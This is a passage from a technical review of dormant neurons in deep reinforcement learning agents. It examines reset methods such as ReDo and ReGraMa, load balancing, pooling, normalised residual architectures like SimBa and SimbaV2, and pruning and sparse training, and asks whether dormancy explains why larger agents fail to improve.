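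The measurements in the same study fit the dormancy explanation less well than those from Atari. Impala's dense layer started with a larger share of dormant neurons than Impoola's, but that share fell during training until the two were level. Impoola still performed better, so lasting dormancy in the dense layer cannot explain its advantage. The clearest difference was in the encoder's second convolutional layer, where dormancy rose in Impala and fell in Impoola. Trumpp and colleagues also tried ReDo on the Impala network and saw no improvement. They caution that ReDo was designed for value-learning agents and that their training runs were fairly short.

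An image-based agent can also improve greatly with little change in dormancy. In *Hadamax Encoding*, Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) modified PQN's encoder. They replaced the large strides of its convolutions with max pooling over small regions, multiplied the outputs of parallel layers together, and used a smoother activation function than ReLU. They still flattened the feature maps because they expected global averaging to blur the strongest features. The modified agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 80% higher than the original PQN's.

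Kooi and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if its output barely varied across a batch. By that measure, fewer than 8% of the neurons in the last hidden layer were dead after training in either version. The researchers do not expect the slight reduction in dead neurons to explain the gain. Their main comparison shows that better features can raise scores when dormancy is already low, which makes it harder to attribute the gains from pooling to reduced dormancy. It does not show what limits larger networks, because it changed the encoder's design without testing a range of widths.

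### Larger images

The dense layer also grows when an agent receives higher-resolution images, even if the number of filters and neurons stays the same. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* used this effect to compare Impala with Impoola on Procgen at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. The encoder reduces each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a 64 × 64 image produces 8 × 8 maps and a 112 × 112 image produces 14 × 14 maps. With 96 maps and 256 neurons, the flattened connection grows from about 1.6 million to 4.8 million weights. With pooling, it has 24,576 weights at every resolution.

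In the easy setting, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Impala's share of dormant neurons rose steadily with resolution, and its performance mostly failed to improve beyond 80 × 80 pixels. Impoola had fewer dormant neurons and kept improving up to 112 × 112. Its best score on unseen levels was 0.674 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.527 for Impala.

The hard setting has more difficult games, more training levels and four times as many training steps. In this setting, Impala's dormant share fell slightly as resolution rose, and its performance improved. Impoola again had a lower and more stable dormant share. Low dormancy and good performance went together in both settings. Adding weights to the dense layer is not enough to raise dormancy, because the same increase in resolution enlarges Impala's dense layer by the same amount in both settings, yet dormancy fell in the hard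 setting and rose in the other.

The study suggests that harder tasks lead a network to use more of its neurons. Similarly, the multi-task robot agents had almost no dormant neurons when they trained on 50 tasks. However, the hard setting also differs in its training length and number of levels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

Unlike in the Atari agents, the dormant neurons in Impala accumulated mainly in convolutional layers near the start of the encoder, inside its first residual blocks. The share of dormant neurons in the dense layer was about the same with and without pooling. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* suggests that the huge dense layer may disrupt the gradients that reach these early layers, but does not test this. The residual connections around these layers may limit the harm.

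The conflict with the Atari results could come from differences in the agents or in how their networks were enlarged. Sokar and Castro trained Rainbow and added neurons to the dense layer, while the resolution study trained PPO and kept that layer at 256 neurons. Because Impala and Impoola both have dense layers of this size, an equal dormant share means an equal number of dormant neurons, not a larger number in Impala as the study argues. However, each dormant neuron leaves more weights idle in Impala. With 96 × 96 images, it leaves 13,824 idle, compared with 96 in Impoola.

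In another variant, reducing Impala's dense layer from 256 neurons to 50 lowered its scores on the training levels but raised them on unseen levels, at both resolutions tested. This suggests that the layer was not short of active neurons. If a shortage had been limiting scores on unseen levels, removing four fifths of the layer should have lowered them further. The smaller layer probably helped by making it harder for the agent to memorise its training levels.

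Resolution is also an imperfect substitute for network size. A sharper image adds inputs to each neuron in the dense layer without adding neurons, and it lets the agent see small objects that were previously blurred, which can change both dormancy and performance. The study also varied the encoder's width, but its main dormancy comparison is across resolutions, so it provides better evidence about flattening than about the effect of using a wider network on the same images.

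## Reviving dormant neurons in larger networks

Most of the evidence on network size is correlational, because researchers enlarged an agent and then recorded its dormancy and score. To test directly whether dormant neurons limit larger agents, researchers have to reactivate those neurons and change nothing else. ReDo, the method Sokar and colleagues proposed when they named the phenomenon, comes close to this.

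### How ReDo works

Every $F$ training steps, ReDo does the following:

1. It scores all neurons on a batch of states.
2. It selects those with a score at or below the threshold $\tau$.
3. It redraws their incoming weights from the distribution used to initialise the network.
4. It sets their outgoing weights to zero.

Sokar and colleagues used an interval of 1,000 steps for DQN and 200,000 for SAC.

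Setting the outgoing weights to zero protects what the agent has already learned. Neuron $j$ in the next layer receives the sum

$$z_j(x) = b_j + \sum_k v_{jk}\,h_k(x)$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the output of neuron $k$ on input $x$, $v_{jk}$ is the weight from $k$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. Resetting neuron $i$ changes this sum by $-v_{ji}h_i(x)$, because its old contribution disappears and its new one is multiplied by zero. At $\tau = 0$ the old output was already zero, so the network's output stays exactly the same. At a higher threshold the output changes a little. A weakly active neuron with an output of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 2, for example, takes 0.1 from the sum when it is reset.

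He and Liu point out that the guarantee at $\tau = 0$ covers only the inputs in the batch. If a dormant neuron responds to a rare state outside the batch, resetting it erases that response.

A revived neuron's outgoing weights learn first. Their gradient depends on the neuron's new output, which is usually above zero for some inputs. The gradient on its incoming weights passes back through the outgoing weights, which start at zero, so it is also zero until the first update changes them. If the new neuron outputs zero on every input, neither set of weights can learn. This is a risk in layers whose inputs lie far from zero, where up to half of randomly drawn neurons start out this way. ReDo greatly reduced dormancy in the DQN experiments but did not eliminate it.

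Sokar and colleagues also tried drawing the outgoing weights at random. On five Atari games, this gave lower scores than setting them to zero, because the random weights disturbed the network's output. Rescaling the incoming weights to match those of active neurons worked about as well as redrawing them from the initial distribution.

### Frequent updates without the collapse

The best evidence for ReDo comes from agents that update often. Sokar and colleagues compared DQNs with and without ReDo at four replay ratios, on 17 Atari games with five seeds each. ReDo prevented the collapse at the higher ratios, and the agents benefited from the additional updates. Results were similar when the DQN used the Impala network, when its targets included three real rewards instead of one, and when DrQ(ε) trained on Atari 100K at ratios of up to 8.

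In another comparison, every agent made the same number of updates, so those with a higher replay ratio played fewer frames. With ReDo, agents at a ratio of 1 scored nearly as well after 2.5 million frames as agents at a ratio of 0.25 did after 10 million. Plain DQN got worse at the higher ratio. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed weight decay, periodic resets of the last layer, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter.

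These results show that ReDo helps, but it may do more than revive silent neurons. In the game Demon Attack, it raised the effective rank of the penultimate layer from 449 to 471 out of 512. A neuron that always outputs zero adds nothing to the rank, so even without ReDo at least 449 of the 512 neurons must have responded to some states, and at most about 12% were completely silent. If the layer's dormant share at $\tau = 0.1$ was much higher than 12%, most of the neurons that ReDo reset were weakly active. Replacing weak features with new ones could help an agent even if few of its neurons are silent.

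### Width with and without ReDo

Sokar and colleagues then tested ReDo on DQNs at one, two and four times the standard width, with a replay ratio of 1. Widening the network without ReDo had helped only slightly and left the share of dormant neurons about the same. With ReDo, performance seemed to improve as the network grew, which supports the view that dormant neurons limit the benefit of larger networks.

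In the same experiment, the agent without ReDo at four times the standard width scored far below the standard-width agent with ReDo. The wider agent had more active neurons unless over 75% of its neurons were dormant. A shortage of active neurons is therefore hard to accept as the explanation, and ReDo must do something besides increase their number. It may keep supplying neurons that early training has not yet shaped, which an agent with changing targets may need more than additional old ones.

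A second width test is less favourable to ReDo. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, trained DQNs with the Impala network on 15 Atari games at the default replay ratio of 0.25. The plain agents got steadily worse as they widened, but agents improved with width when the researchers gradually removed 95% of the weights during training, starting with the smallest. This pruning outperformed ReDo at every width. Most of the four alternatives to pruning (ReDo, last-layer resets, weight decay and a form of normalisation) performed worse as the network widened.

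A badly chosen threshold probably does not explain the gap between ReDo and pruning. The researchers tested ReDo at three times the standard width with thresholds of 0, 0.025, 0.1 and 0.3, and used the best, 0.1, in the comparison. Pruning also reduced dormancy in the four games where the researchers measured dormancy, but it shrank the weights and reduced interference between gradients too. If dormant neurons had been the only obstacle to using a wider network, ReDo agents should have performed closer to the pruned agents.

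The two tests differ in both architecture and replay ratio. ReDo may make width more useful mainly when frequent updates have already made many neurons dormant. Comparing widths at several replay ratios with the same base architecture would show whether this is true.

### Removing neurons and resetting the wrong ones

As described earlier, permanently removing dormant neurons did not change the performance of DQN and SAC agents, so the dormant neurons themselves do no harm. If they limit the agent at all, it is because active neurons in their place could have helped it learn later.

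This result limits what dormancy can explain. Removing a large network's dormant neurons leaves a smaller network that should perform just as well, so dormancy could explain why a larger agent fails to improve. For it to do worse than a small agent, there must also be something wrong with its remaining neurons, or too few of them. However, the removal test used a threshold of zero, so it provides little evidence about the weakly active neurons that ReDo resets at a threshold of 0.1.

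Sokar and colleagues also tested whether it matters which neurons are reset. They reset neurons every 1,000 steps, following a fixed schedule that lowered the percentage reset from 10% to zero over training. Performance collapsed when they chose neurons at random or chose the most active ones, but not when they chose the least active ones, so the benefit depends on which neurons are reset.

The test is weaker evidence that the dormant neurons harmed the agent. Resetting an active neuron sets its outgoing weights to zero and removes something the network uses, so it would hurt the agent whether or not dormancy matters. A better control would add the same number of new neurons and leave the dormant ones in place. If that worked as well as ReDo, the benefit would come from adding new neurons, not from removing dormant ones.

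### Spare capacity in SAC

ReDo did not improve SAC at its usual width of 256 neurons per layer on four MuJoCo tasks, although it avoided the losses that full resets and weight decay caused in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suggest that these networks are larger than the tasks need, so losing some neurons costs nothing. To test this, they trained narrower networks on Ant, a four-legged walking task, with five seeds:

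| Width | SAC | SAC with ReDo |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3,964 ± 953 | 4,472 ± 648 |
| A quarter | 2,016 ± 102 | 2,115 ± 212 |

ReDo raised the average return by 13% at half width and by 5% at a quarter of the width. The gain at half width fits the idea of spare capacity, but if capacity were the issue, the smallest network should have benefited at least as much. The error margins are larger than the gain at half width, so the results are too uncertain to show whether capacity was the issue.

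The result also contrasts with the DQN width test, where ReDo helped more as the network grew. In SAC, ReDo helped somewhat at half width and not at all at full width. If spare capacity is the reason, enlarging such a network further would add neurons that the task does not need, and reviving them would not improve the network.

ReDo also had few chances to help these SAC agents. It ran every 200,000 steps, or only about five times in a million steps of training, and at a threshold of 0 it reset only neurons that were silent on the whole batch.

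### Gradient-guided resets in deeper networks

Larger agents for continuous control usually have residual connections and layer normalisation, where a neuron's activation is a poor guide to whether it can still learn. Liu and colleagues therefore combined ReDo's reset procedure with their gradient-based score, GraMa, to make ReGraMa. It resets neurons every 1,000 steps, as ReDo does in their experiments.

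The researchers compared ReGraMa and ReDo on BRO-net. With the default network, ReGraMa achieved higher returns than both ReDo and the plain agent on four dog and humanoid tasks, and left fewer neurons inactive by its own measure. They then increased the number of residual blocks in the actor and critic, up to four. Averaged over the four tasks, with 12 seeds per method, ReGraMa kept improving performance as the network got deeper. ReDo helped only marginally at best, and it lowered performance in the network with twice the depth.

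Another comparison on BRO-net included other ways of restoring a network's ability to learn. The scores in the table are scaled so that the plain agent's performance is 1.0, and each is the mean of three runs. ReBorn treats overactive neurons as well as dormant ones. Shrink-and-perturb shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise, rather than targeting particular neurons.

| Method | Humanoid Stand | Humanoid Run | Dog Stand | Dog Walk |
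|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Continual Backprop | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| ReBorn | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| ReDo | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

ReDo helped on one task and did slightly worse than no treatment on the other three. ReGraMa was the only method with a gain on every task, though with three runs each, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

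Part of ReGraMa's advantage may come from resetting layer normalisation parameters, not just from choosing better neurons. Layer normalisation usually ends by multiplying each neuron's value by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. Liu and colleagues found that these parameters tend to be inactive too, so their implementation of ReGraMa also resets them, which improved performance. These resets could matter a great deal for revival. Suppose a neuron has a scale of 0.1 and a shift of −0.5. Its normalised value usually lies between about −3 and 3, so the ReLU receives something between −0.8 and −0.2 and outputs zero. Redrawing the incoming weights changes the normalised value but not its usual range, so the neuron still outputs zero. Running ReDo with the same resets would show how much of ReGraMa's lead comes from the gradient score.

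Liu and colleagues also varied how many neurons ReGraMa reset on Dog Walk, which produced four agents with different shares of inactive neurons. Agents with a higher share performed worse. This is closer to a causal test than comparing different networks, because the researchers controlled the share. But the agents with fewer inactive neurons had also received more resets, so some other effect of resetting could explain the trend.

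The depth results show that gradient-guided resets still work in deeper networks. They would show that inactive neurons are what stops networks from scaling only if the returns of ReGraMa agents rose more steeply with depth than those of plain agents.

### Why ReDo can fail

ReDo has given little benefit in several other agents. In their study of simplicial embeddings, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it at thresholds of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on five simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, with six seeds. At all three thresholds, the agent performed about the same as it did without ReDo. Liu and colleagues found that ReDo brought only marginal gains to DACER, an agent whose policy is a diffusion model. When they replaced the ReLU in SAC with tanh or the sigmoid, ReDo sometimes did worse than no treatment.

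How a method revives dormant neurons also matters, so such failures don't necessarily mean that these neurons are harmless. In the StarCraft experiments described earlier, applying ReDo to dormant neurons left the win rate near 50%. Liu, Gao and colleagues also applied their own repair method, KNIFE, to dormant neurons and reached 55.4%. KNIFE reached 60.9% when applied to stagnant neurons, but only 46.1% when applied to neurons that were not stagnant. Using KNIFE instead of ReDo on dormant neurons thus raised the win rate by about five points, a difference as large as the effect of switching ReDo from dormant to stagnant neurons.

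Training with ReDo can even leave a network with more dormant neurons than training without it. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) tested ReDo in supervised learning with a ResNet-18 image classifier. The classifier began with five of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and received five more every 200 epochs. At a threshold of 0.01, 62.3% of its neurons were dormant at the end of training with ReDo, compared with 50.0% without it. Accuracy over the last tasks was 72.7% with ReDo and 74.4% without it. A network retrained from scratch for each new set of categories reached 76.6%.

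The difference in dormancy is far larger than the variation between seeds, and Robine and colleagues had tried several thresholds and reset intervals before choosing the best. Continual Backprop, which also resets individual neurons, kept dormancy below 5% and reached 76.7%. The failure is therefore specific to how ReDo selects and resets neurons. Continual Backprop replaces neurons slowly and does not reset a new one during its first 1,000 updates, whereas ReDo ran every 100 steps and did not protect new neurons.

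Robine and colleagues do not explain why dormancy rose. Their classifier uses batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values across a batch and then applies a learned scale and shift. These scale and shift parameters are one possible cause. If ReDo leaves them unchanged, a neuron they have silenced will stay silent even with new weights. Resetting neurons that are only weakly active could then remove useful features without adding working ones. Resetting the parameters along with the weights would test this.

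ReDo helped on another benchmark, in which Robine and colleagues trained a small network without normalisation on 2,000 tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two categories of ImageNet photographs apart. Final accuracy was 81.7% with ReDo and 79.0% without. When the network had batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, it reached 88.8%, and adding ReDo made no difference. This matches the results from reinforcement learning, where ReDo works best in plain networks. One possible reason is that layer normalisation lets some gradient reach silent neurons, as *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* explains.

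Even where ReDo removed almost all the silent neurons, many of the others became active too often. Robine and colleagues recorded each neuron's firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which its sum is positive. In the small network, many neurons fired on nearly every input early in training and on 75% to 95% of inputs later. A ReLU neuron that is always on is linear, because it passes its sum through unchanged, yet it counts as healthy under the dormancy score. In experiments by Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, some networks with many nearly linear neurons never did better than random guessing on later tasks, even though their activation function prevented dormancy. A low share of dormant neurons after a treatment therefore does not prove that the network has recovered.

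### Keeping neurons active without resets

Resetting a neuron changes all of its weights at once. Robine and colleagues tested a smaller intervention, called load balancing, which adds an adjustable offset to each neuron's input sum. After each batch, the offset goes up by 0.001 if the neuron fires on too few inputs and down by the same amount if it fires on too many. In their main experiments, the target was about half of all inputs.

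They added load balancing to Rainbow with layer normalisation and trained it on six Atari games with five seeds. Of the four agents compared, this one scored highest in four games and tied for highest in the other two. In Demon Attack, where layer normalisation alone left most neurons firing rarely, load balancing raised the human-normalised score from 47.8 to 55.9. In BattleZone, where the neurons were already more active, the score did not change. Continual Backprop scored lower than layer normalisation alone in four of the six games.

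The load-balancing result is better evidence than a reset that activity itself matters, because load balancing does not redraw weights or erase what a neuron has learned. However, it also restrains neurons that fire too often, so it affects more than dormancy. The experiment used only one network size, so it does not show whether larger agents would benefit more.

Changing the training data can also keep neurons active. Wu and colleagues trained SAC agents with the SimBa architecture, sampling recent experience more often than old experience. On humanoid tasks, this reduced inactivity as measured by GraMa, mainly in the middle and later stages of training. It also outperformed ReGraMa on the humanoid running task. Favouring old experience increased inactivity and lowered returns. Inactive neurons may therefore be partly a symptom of weak learning signals, which resetting the neurons would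 not fix.

### What revival can establish about scaling

Whether revival makes size more useful depends on four results: a small and a large agent, each with and without the treatment. If $P$ is performance, the quantity of interest is

$$I = \big(P^{\text{revived}}_{\text{large}} - P^{\text{revived}}_{\text{small}}\big) - \big(P^{\text{plain}}_{\text{large}} - P^{\text{plain}}_{\text{small}}\big)$$

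Suppose revival raises a small agent's score from 1.0 to 1.3 and a large agent's from 0.9 to 1.2. Both improve by 0.3, so $I$ is zero, and the large agent is still worse than the small one. Revival is worth using here, but it does not fix the failure to scale. If the large agent reached 1.5 instead, $I$ would be 0.3, and the larger network would be the better choice.

$I$ appears to be positive most clearly in the DQN width test at a replay ratio of 1. However, the dormant share in those DQNs did not rise with width, so the test cannot show that larger agents fail because dormancy rises. It suggests that dormancy, or something else that ReDo corrects, can keep agents from benefiting from size even when it affects small and large networks equally.

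Nobody has run an equally specific test on the agents in which dormancy did rise with size. Full resets improved the performance of the large SimBa agents of Ma and colleagues, but a full reset changes every weight. Resetting only the inactive neurons, in both the 4.5-million-parameter and the 109-million-parameter network, would test more directly whether reviving them helps. Because these networks use layer normalisation, researchers should choose neurons by their gradients as well as their activations, and reset the scale and shift parameters in some runs.

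The experiment should also measure whether the treatment reduced dormancy in both networks, since the CIFAR-100 result shows it may not. If dormancy fell and the large agent still did no better than the small one, dormant neurons would be an unlikely cause of the failure. If the large agent overtook the small one, dormancy would be a much more likely cause. Comparing resets with load balancing would then help show whether the large agent needed active neurons or new ones.

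## Architectures and sparse connections that let larger agents improve

Reviving neurons repairs a network after some have gone dormant. Other researchers designed networks that train well at large sizes from the start, and several of their agents kept improving at sizes where plain networks fail. If dormant neurons are the reason large agents fail to improve, these designs should keep dormancy low. That is hard to check because much of this work measures the sizes of weights and gradients instead of dormancy, and most designs change several things at once.

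### Normalised residual networks

Two designs from 2024, BRO and SimBa, made larger critics practical in continuous control. Both combine layer normalisation with residual connections. BRO also penalises large weights, explores optimistically, updates often and resets its networks periodically. SimBa changes only the network architecture.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out how SimBa works. It first standardises each number in the observation, using a running mean and variance. A linear layer turns the result into features $h^0$, which pass through a stack of residual blocks:

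$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{l-1})\big)$$

Here, MLP is a small network with one hidden ReLU layer. After the last block, the network normalises the features again, and a linear layer produces the output.

Standardising the observation stops a sensor with large readings from dominating the others. It also centres the inputs on zero, which may help keep ReLU neurons alive, as subtracting the average screen did in Norton's Atari agents. Layer normalisation gives every block inputs of the same overall size, however large the features have become.

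Residual connections protect the gradient by letting part of it bypass the blocks and reach the first layer undiminished. Without them, if ten layers each halved the gradient, only about a thousandth of it would reach the first layer. But each residual block adds to the signal, so a deep stack can make the features and gradients too large. *Mind the Phase* (2026), which applies SimBa to walking robots, therefore multiplies each block's contribution by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of blocks. If the contributions are independent and equal in size, their sum then stays about the same size at any depth.

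Residual connections also make dormancy less harmful. If every neuron inside a block goes dormant, the block passes on its input almost unchanged, so the network loses some depth but little information. This may happen in the Impala encoder. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* suggests that the encoder's first group of residual blocks, where dormant neurons were concentrated, barely altered the signal. A residual network could therefore scale well because it tolerates dormant neurons, even if it doesn't prevent them.

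### Controlling the weights as well

Layer normalisation controls the features but lets the weights grow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, explain why this matters. Multiplying the weights $W$ before a normalisation by a positive number $c$ does not change the output:

$$\text{Norm}(cWx) = \text{Norm}(Wx)$$

However, the gradient becomes $c$ times smaller. If the weights double in size, the gradient halves, so a step of plain gradient descent changes them by a quarter as much relative to their size. With Adam, whose steps depend little on the gradient's overall size, the relative change halves. Learning can therefore slow throughout a network without any neuron going dormant.

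SimbaV2, the architecture that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes this effect by fixing the size of the weights. After each update, it rescales every weight vector to length 1. It also rescales the features to length 1 in place of layer normalisation, and separate learned factors set the scale where the network needs one. The residual connection becomes a weighted average of a block's input $h^l$ and its output $\tilde h^l$, again rescaled to length 1:

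$$h^{l+1} = \text{Norm}\big((1-\alpha)\odot h^l + \alpha\odot\tilde h^l\big)$$

The learned weights $\alpha$ start at $1/(L+1)$ in a network with $L$ blocks, so a two-block network begins by taking a third of each result from the block and two thirds from its input. SimbaV2 also steadies the gradients when rewards vary in size by dividing rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, and by having its critic predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single value.

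Lee and colleagues widened the critic from 128 to 1,024 neurons, increasing its parameters from 0.3 million to 17.8 million. On the dog and humanoid tasks of the Control Suite, both SimBa and SimbaV2 improved as the critic grew. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, the two were about equal at the smallest size, but SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving.

SimBa's gains on the Control Suite do not contradict the decline that Ma and colleagues found in their SimBa experiments, because that decline began only beyond a width of 1,024. For the same reason, this test does not show whether SimbaV2 would avoid the decline at larger sizes. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping (2026)* used SimbaV2's changes with critics of 51.5 million parameters instead of 6.4 million. Every controller tested improved substantially, but the size and the algorithm changed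 together, so the gain may not come from size.

SimbaV2 also made better use of frequent updates. The table gives average normalised scores over 57 control tasks:

| Agent | Replay ratio of 2 or less | Replay ratio of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.554 | not reported |
| BRO | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| SimBa | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.892 | 0.911 |

Without resets, SimBa stopped improving at a replay ratio of 2 on the Control Suite tasks and 1 on the HumanoidBench tasks. SimbaV2 kept improving up to a ratio of 8, and resets made it slightly worse. A version of SimbaV2 with the new critic and reward scaling but without the rescaled weights and features did not benefit from higher ratios, so controlling the size of the weights and features was essential.

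To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues measured the sizes of features, weights and gradients, along with the ratio of gradient size to weight size. In SimBa, that ratio rose in the earlier layers and fell in the output layers, while in SimbaV2 it stayed steady in both. Resets did not help SimbaV2, which suggests that it had lost little plasticity, but none of these measurements shows how many of its neurons were dormant.

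### Larger critics and newer designs

The largest agents of this type have about a billion parameters. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, reached that size with BRO's network. They also changed the training loss and trained on many tasks at once, and they attribute about 60% of their method's total improvement to the enlarged, normalised critic. On nine HumanoidBench tasks, plain critics got worse as they grew, while SimBa and BRO networks improved steadily, whether each agent learned one task or all nine.

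Not all newer designs are this large. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) widened its actor and critic from 128 to 1,024 neurons, and performance generally improved, with smaller gains at the larger sizes. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used six-layer networks with 2.5 million parameters, compared with the 0.2 to 0.5 million common in fast robot simulation. Wider and deeper versions learned faster in wall-clock time.

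FlashSAC combines residual blocks and fixed-length weights with batch normalisation before each ReLU. Unlike layer normalisation, batch normalisation gives each neuron an average of zero across the batch, so a neuron that varies at all must be positive on some inputs. This should make dead units less likely, although the learned shift that follows can still make a neuron negative on every input.

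FlashSAC's main robot experiments also make only two updates for every 1,024 steps of experience. Over 50 million steps, that is about 98,000 updates, compared with about 2.5 million for the DQNs in the 2023 width test. Since frequent updates tend to increase dormancy, FlashSAC's networks may scale well partly because they are updated too few times to deteriorate much. Kim and colleagues showed that each addition to the architecture helped keep weights, features and gradients from growing out of control, but these measurements don't show whether the low number of updates also helped.

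V-Simba adapts SimBa to agents that learn from images. On a task in which a simulated dog learns to stand, V-Simba had a smaller share of dormant neurons at a threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ than DrQ-v2's standard network, and it learned faster. It also had smoother loss surfaces, more varied features and smaller weights. Its last feature maps contain only 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 numbers, which keeps the next layer small.

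V-Simba has 5.0 million parameters, fewer than the 7.2 million in the network it replaced, so it does not show that lower dormancy makes larger networks useful. Kim and colleagues leave larger versions to future work. They treat dormancy as a diagnostic sign and do not use it to predict an agent's final score.

### Width, experts and pruning on Atari

BBF (2023), an Atari agent, replaced the standard DQN encoder with an Impala network at four times its usual width, and performance kept increasing with width. BBF also relies on resets and weight decay, so this result does not show that width helps without them.

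In 2024, Obando-Ceron and others replaced the dense layer after the encoder in Atari agents with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks. In the soft version, each expert receives weighted combinations of the encoder's features, and the agent combines the experts' outputs. Adding experts raised the agents' scores, whereas enlarging ordinary convolutional agents had lowered them. Later tokenisation experiments suggest that the improvement came from how the agent passes on the encoder's output, rather than from dividing the work among experts.

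The gradual pruning that Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested in the same year begins a fifth of the way through training and stops at four fifths, when 95% of the weights are gone. If $p$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed, the fraction of weights removed is

$$s = 0.95\,\big(1-(1-p)^3\big)$$

Most of the removal happens early. Halfway through the pruning period, about 83% of the weights have already gone.

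With pruning, Impala networks improved as they got wider, while unpruned ones got worse. The best pruned agents scored about 60% higher than the original, unwidened network with DQN and about 50% higher with Rainbow. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights by at most nine, so removing 95% of them leaves fewer than half as many as the original network had. Any gain at that width therefore cannot come from having more weights at the end of training. The agent may benefit from having more neurons with fewer inputs each, or from having extra weights early in training.

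The final pattern of connections does not explain the gain by itself. An agent retrained with that pattern from the original starting weights performed worse than both the pruned agent and the dense one. Removing connections gradually must therefore help training in some way that a suitable fixed pattern does not.

The same study partly tested the step-size account, which predicts that dividing the learning rate by the increase in width will prevent the extra dormancy in wider networks. The researchers made the convolutional layers three or five times wider and divided the learning rate by the same number. The dense networks improved but still scored lower than the pruned ones. Overly large steps may therefore be part of the problem, though a better score alone does not show that fewer neurons went dormant.

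Pruning reduced dormancy, shrank the weights, raised the effective rank and made the value estimates less variable, so the gain has several possible explanations. Its benefits were less consistent outside the Impala network. With the original DQN encoder, pruning barely helped DQN, which seemed to improve with width even without it. Pruning improved five-times-wider SAC agents on two of five MuJoCo tasks. It may have helped the Impala agents mainly by thinning the large connection after the encoder. Pooling, which shrinks that connection directly, worked even better than pruning in Rainbow.

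Sparsity must also help in another way, because fixed sparse connections improved large SimBa agents that have no image encoder. A large critic can also be constrained without removing connections. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning (2026)* limits training to low-rank changes in the critic's weights, or changes along relatively few directions. This lowered the critic's loss and improved performance, including in tests with SimbaV2.

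### Scaling the encoder, critic and actor separately

Most of these studies leave open whether architecture or sparsity matters more, and whether every part of an agent needs the same treatment. In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these factors using MR.Q, an agent with three modules that learn in different ways. The encoder learns to predict rewards, the next state's features and whether an episode will end, while the critic and actor learn in the usual way. The encoder does not need convolutional layers when MR.Q works from measurements such as joint positions.

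The researchers tried six network designs. Two had neither layer normalisation nor residual connections, two had only layer normalisation, and two had both. One network in each pair used ReLU and the other used ELU, which replaces ReLU's flat zero for negative sums with a curve that falls towards −1:

$$\text{ELU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & z > 0 \\ e^z - 1 & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They trained each design in five ways. Dense training kept every connection. Static sparse training removed a random 60% of connections before training and kept the remaining set fixed. Dynamic sparse training also kept 60% of connections absent, but at intervals it dropped those with the smallest weights and added the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. Of the other two methods, one moved gradually from dense to sparse and the other from sparse to dense.

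Ma and colleagues tested each module at its normal size and with its width and depth both multiplied by three or by five, using eight seeds on the dog and humanoid running tasks. When they enlarged the critic, they gave it a strong encoder of 37 million parameters so that poor features would not limit its performance. The actor tests used an encoder of the same size and a normal-sized critic.

| Module | Sizes tested, in millions of parameters | Best training for large versions |
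|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2, 37, 154 | Dense is sufficient with the best design |
| Critic | 3, 33, 139 | Dynamic sparse |
| Actor | 1.3, 16, 69 | Static sparse |

Architecture had the largest effect on the encoder. Without layer normalisation, encoders failed to learn properly even at the normal size, and the effective rank collapsed in the case the researchers examined. With layer normalisation, residual connections and ELU, the encoder kept improving up to 154 million parameters under ordinary dense training. The encoder does not learn from bootstrapped value targets, which may be why this architecture was enough.

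The critic was harder to enlarge. At normal size, layer normalisation helped, but the choice of design or training method otherwise made little difference. At larger sizes, dense critics without residual connections collapsed, and even the best designs did not scale well under dense training. Dynamic sparse training, which changes the connections during training, gave the most consistent improvement, beyond what the architecture or a fixed sparse pattern provided.

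Dormancy does not explain all of these failures. In critics with 139 million parameters, dynamic training reduced dormancy, but sparsity raised the effective rank only when the network also had residual connections. Without these connections, the rank collapsed, meaning that the neurons all responded in nearly the same way, and the critics failed even where dormancy was mild.

ELU complicates this result. At a sum of −3, an ELU neuron outputs about −0.95, so it looks active, but it passes back only 5% of the gradient. If many neurons were stuck at such values on every input, few would count as dormant, but the effective rank would be low because their outputs would hardly vary. Some critics with mild dormancy could therefore contain many neurons that had nearly stopped learning. Gradient scores would help distinguish these from active neurons that have become redundant.

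In the actor, too, reducing dormancy did not always improve performance. Replacing ReLU with ELU, which should prevent dead units, made normal-sized actors clearly worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from ReLU's sparser features. Dense training left a substantial share of neurons dormant in large ReLU actors without residual connections, and adding those connections largely prevented this. Static sparsity reduced dormancy most consistently and gave the best scores. Changing the actor's connections during training made learning unstable.

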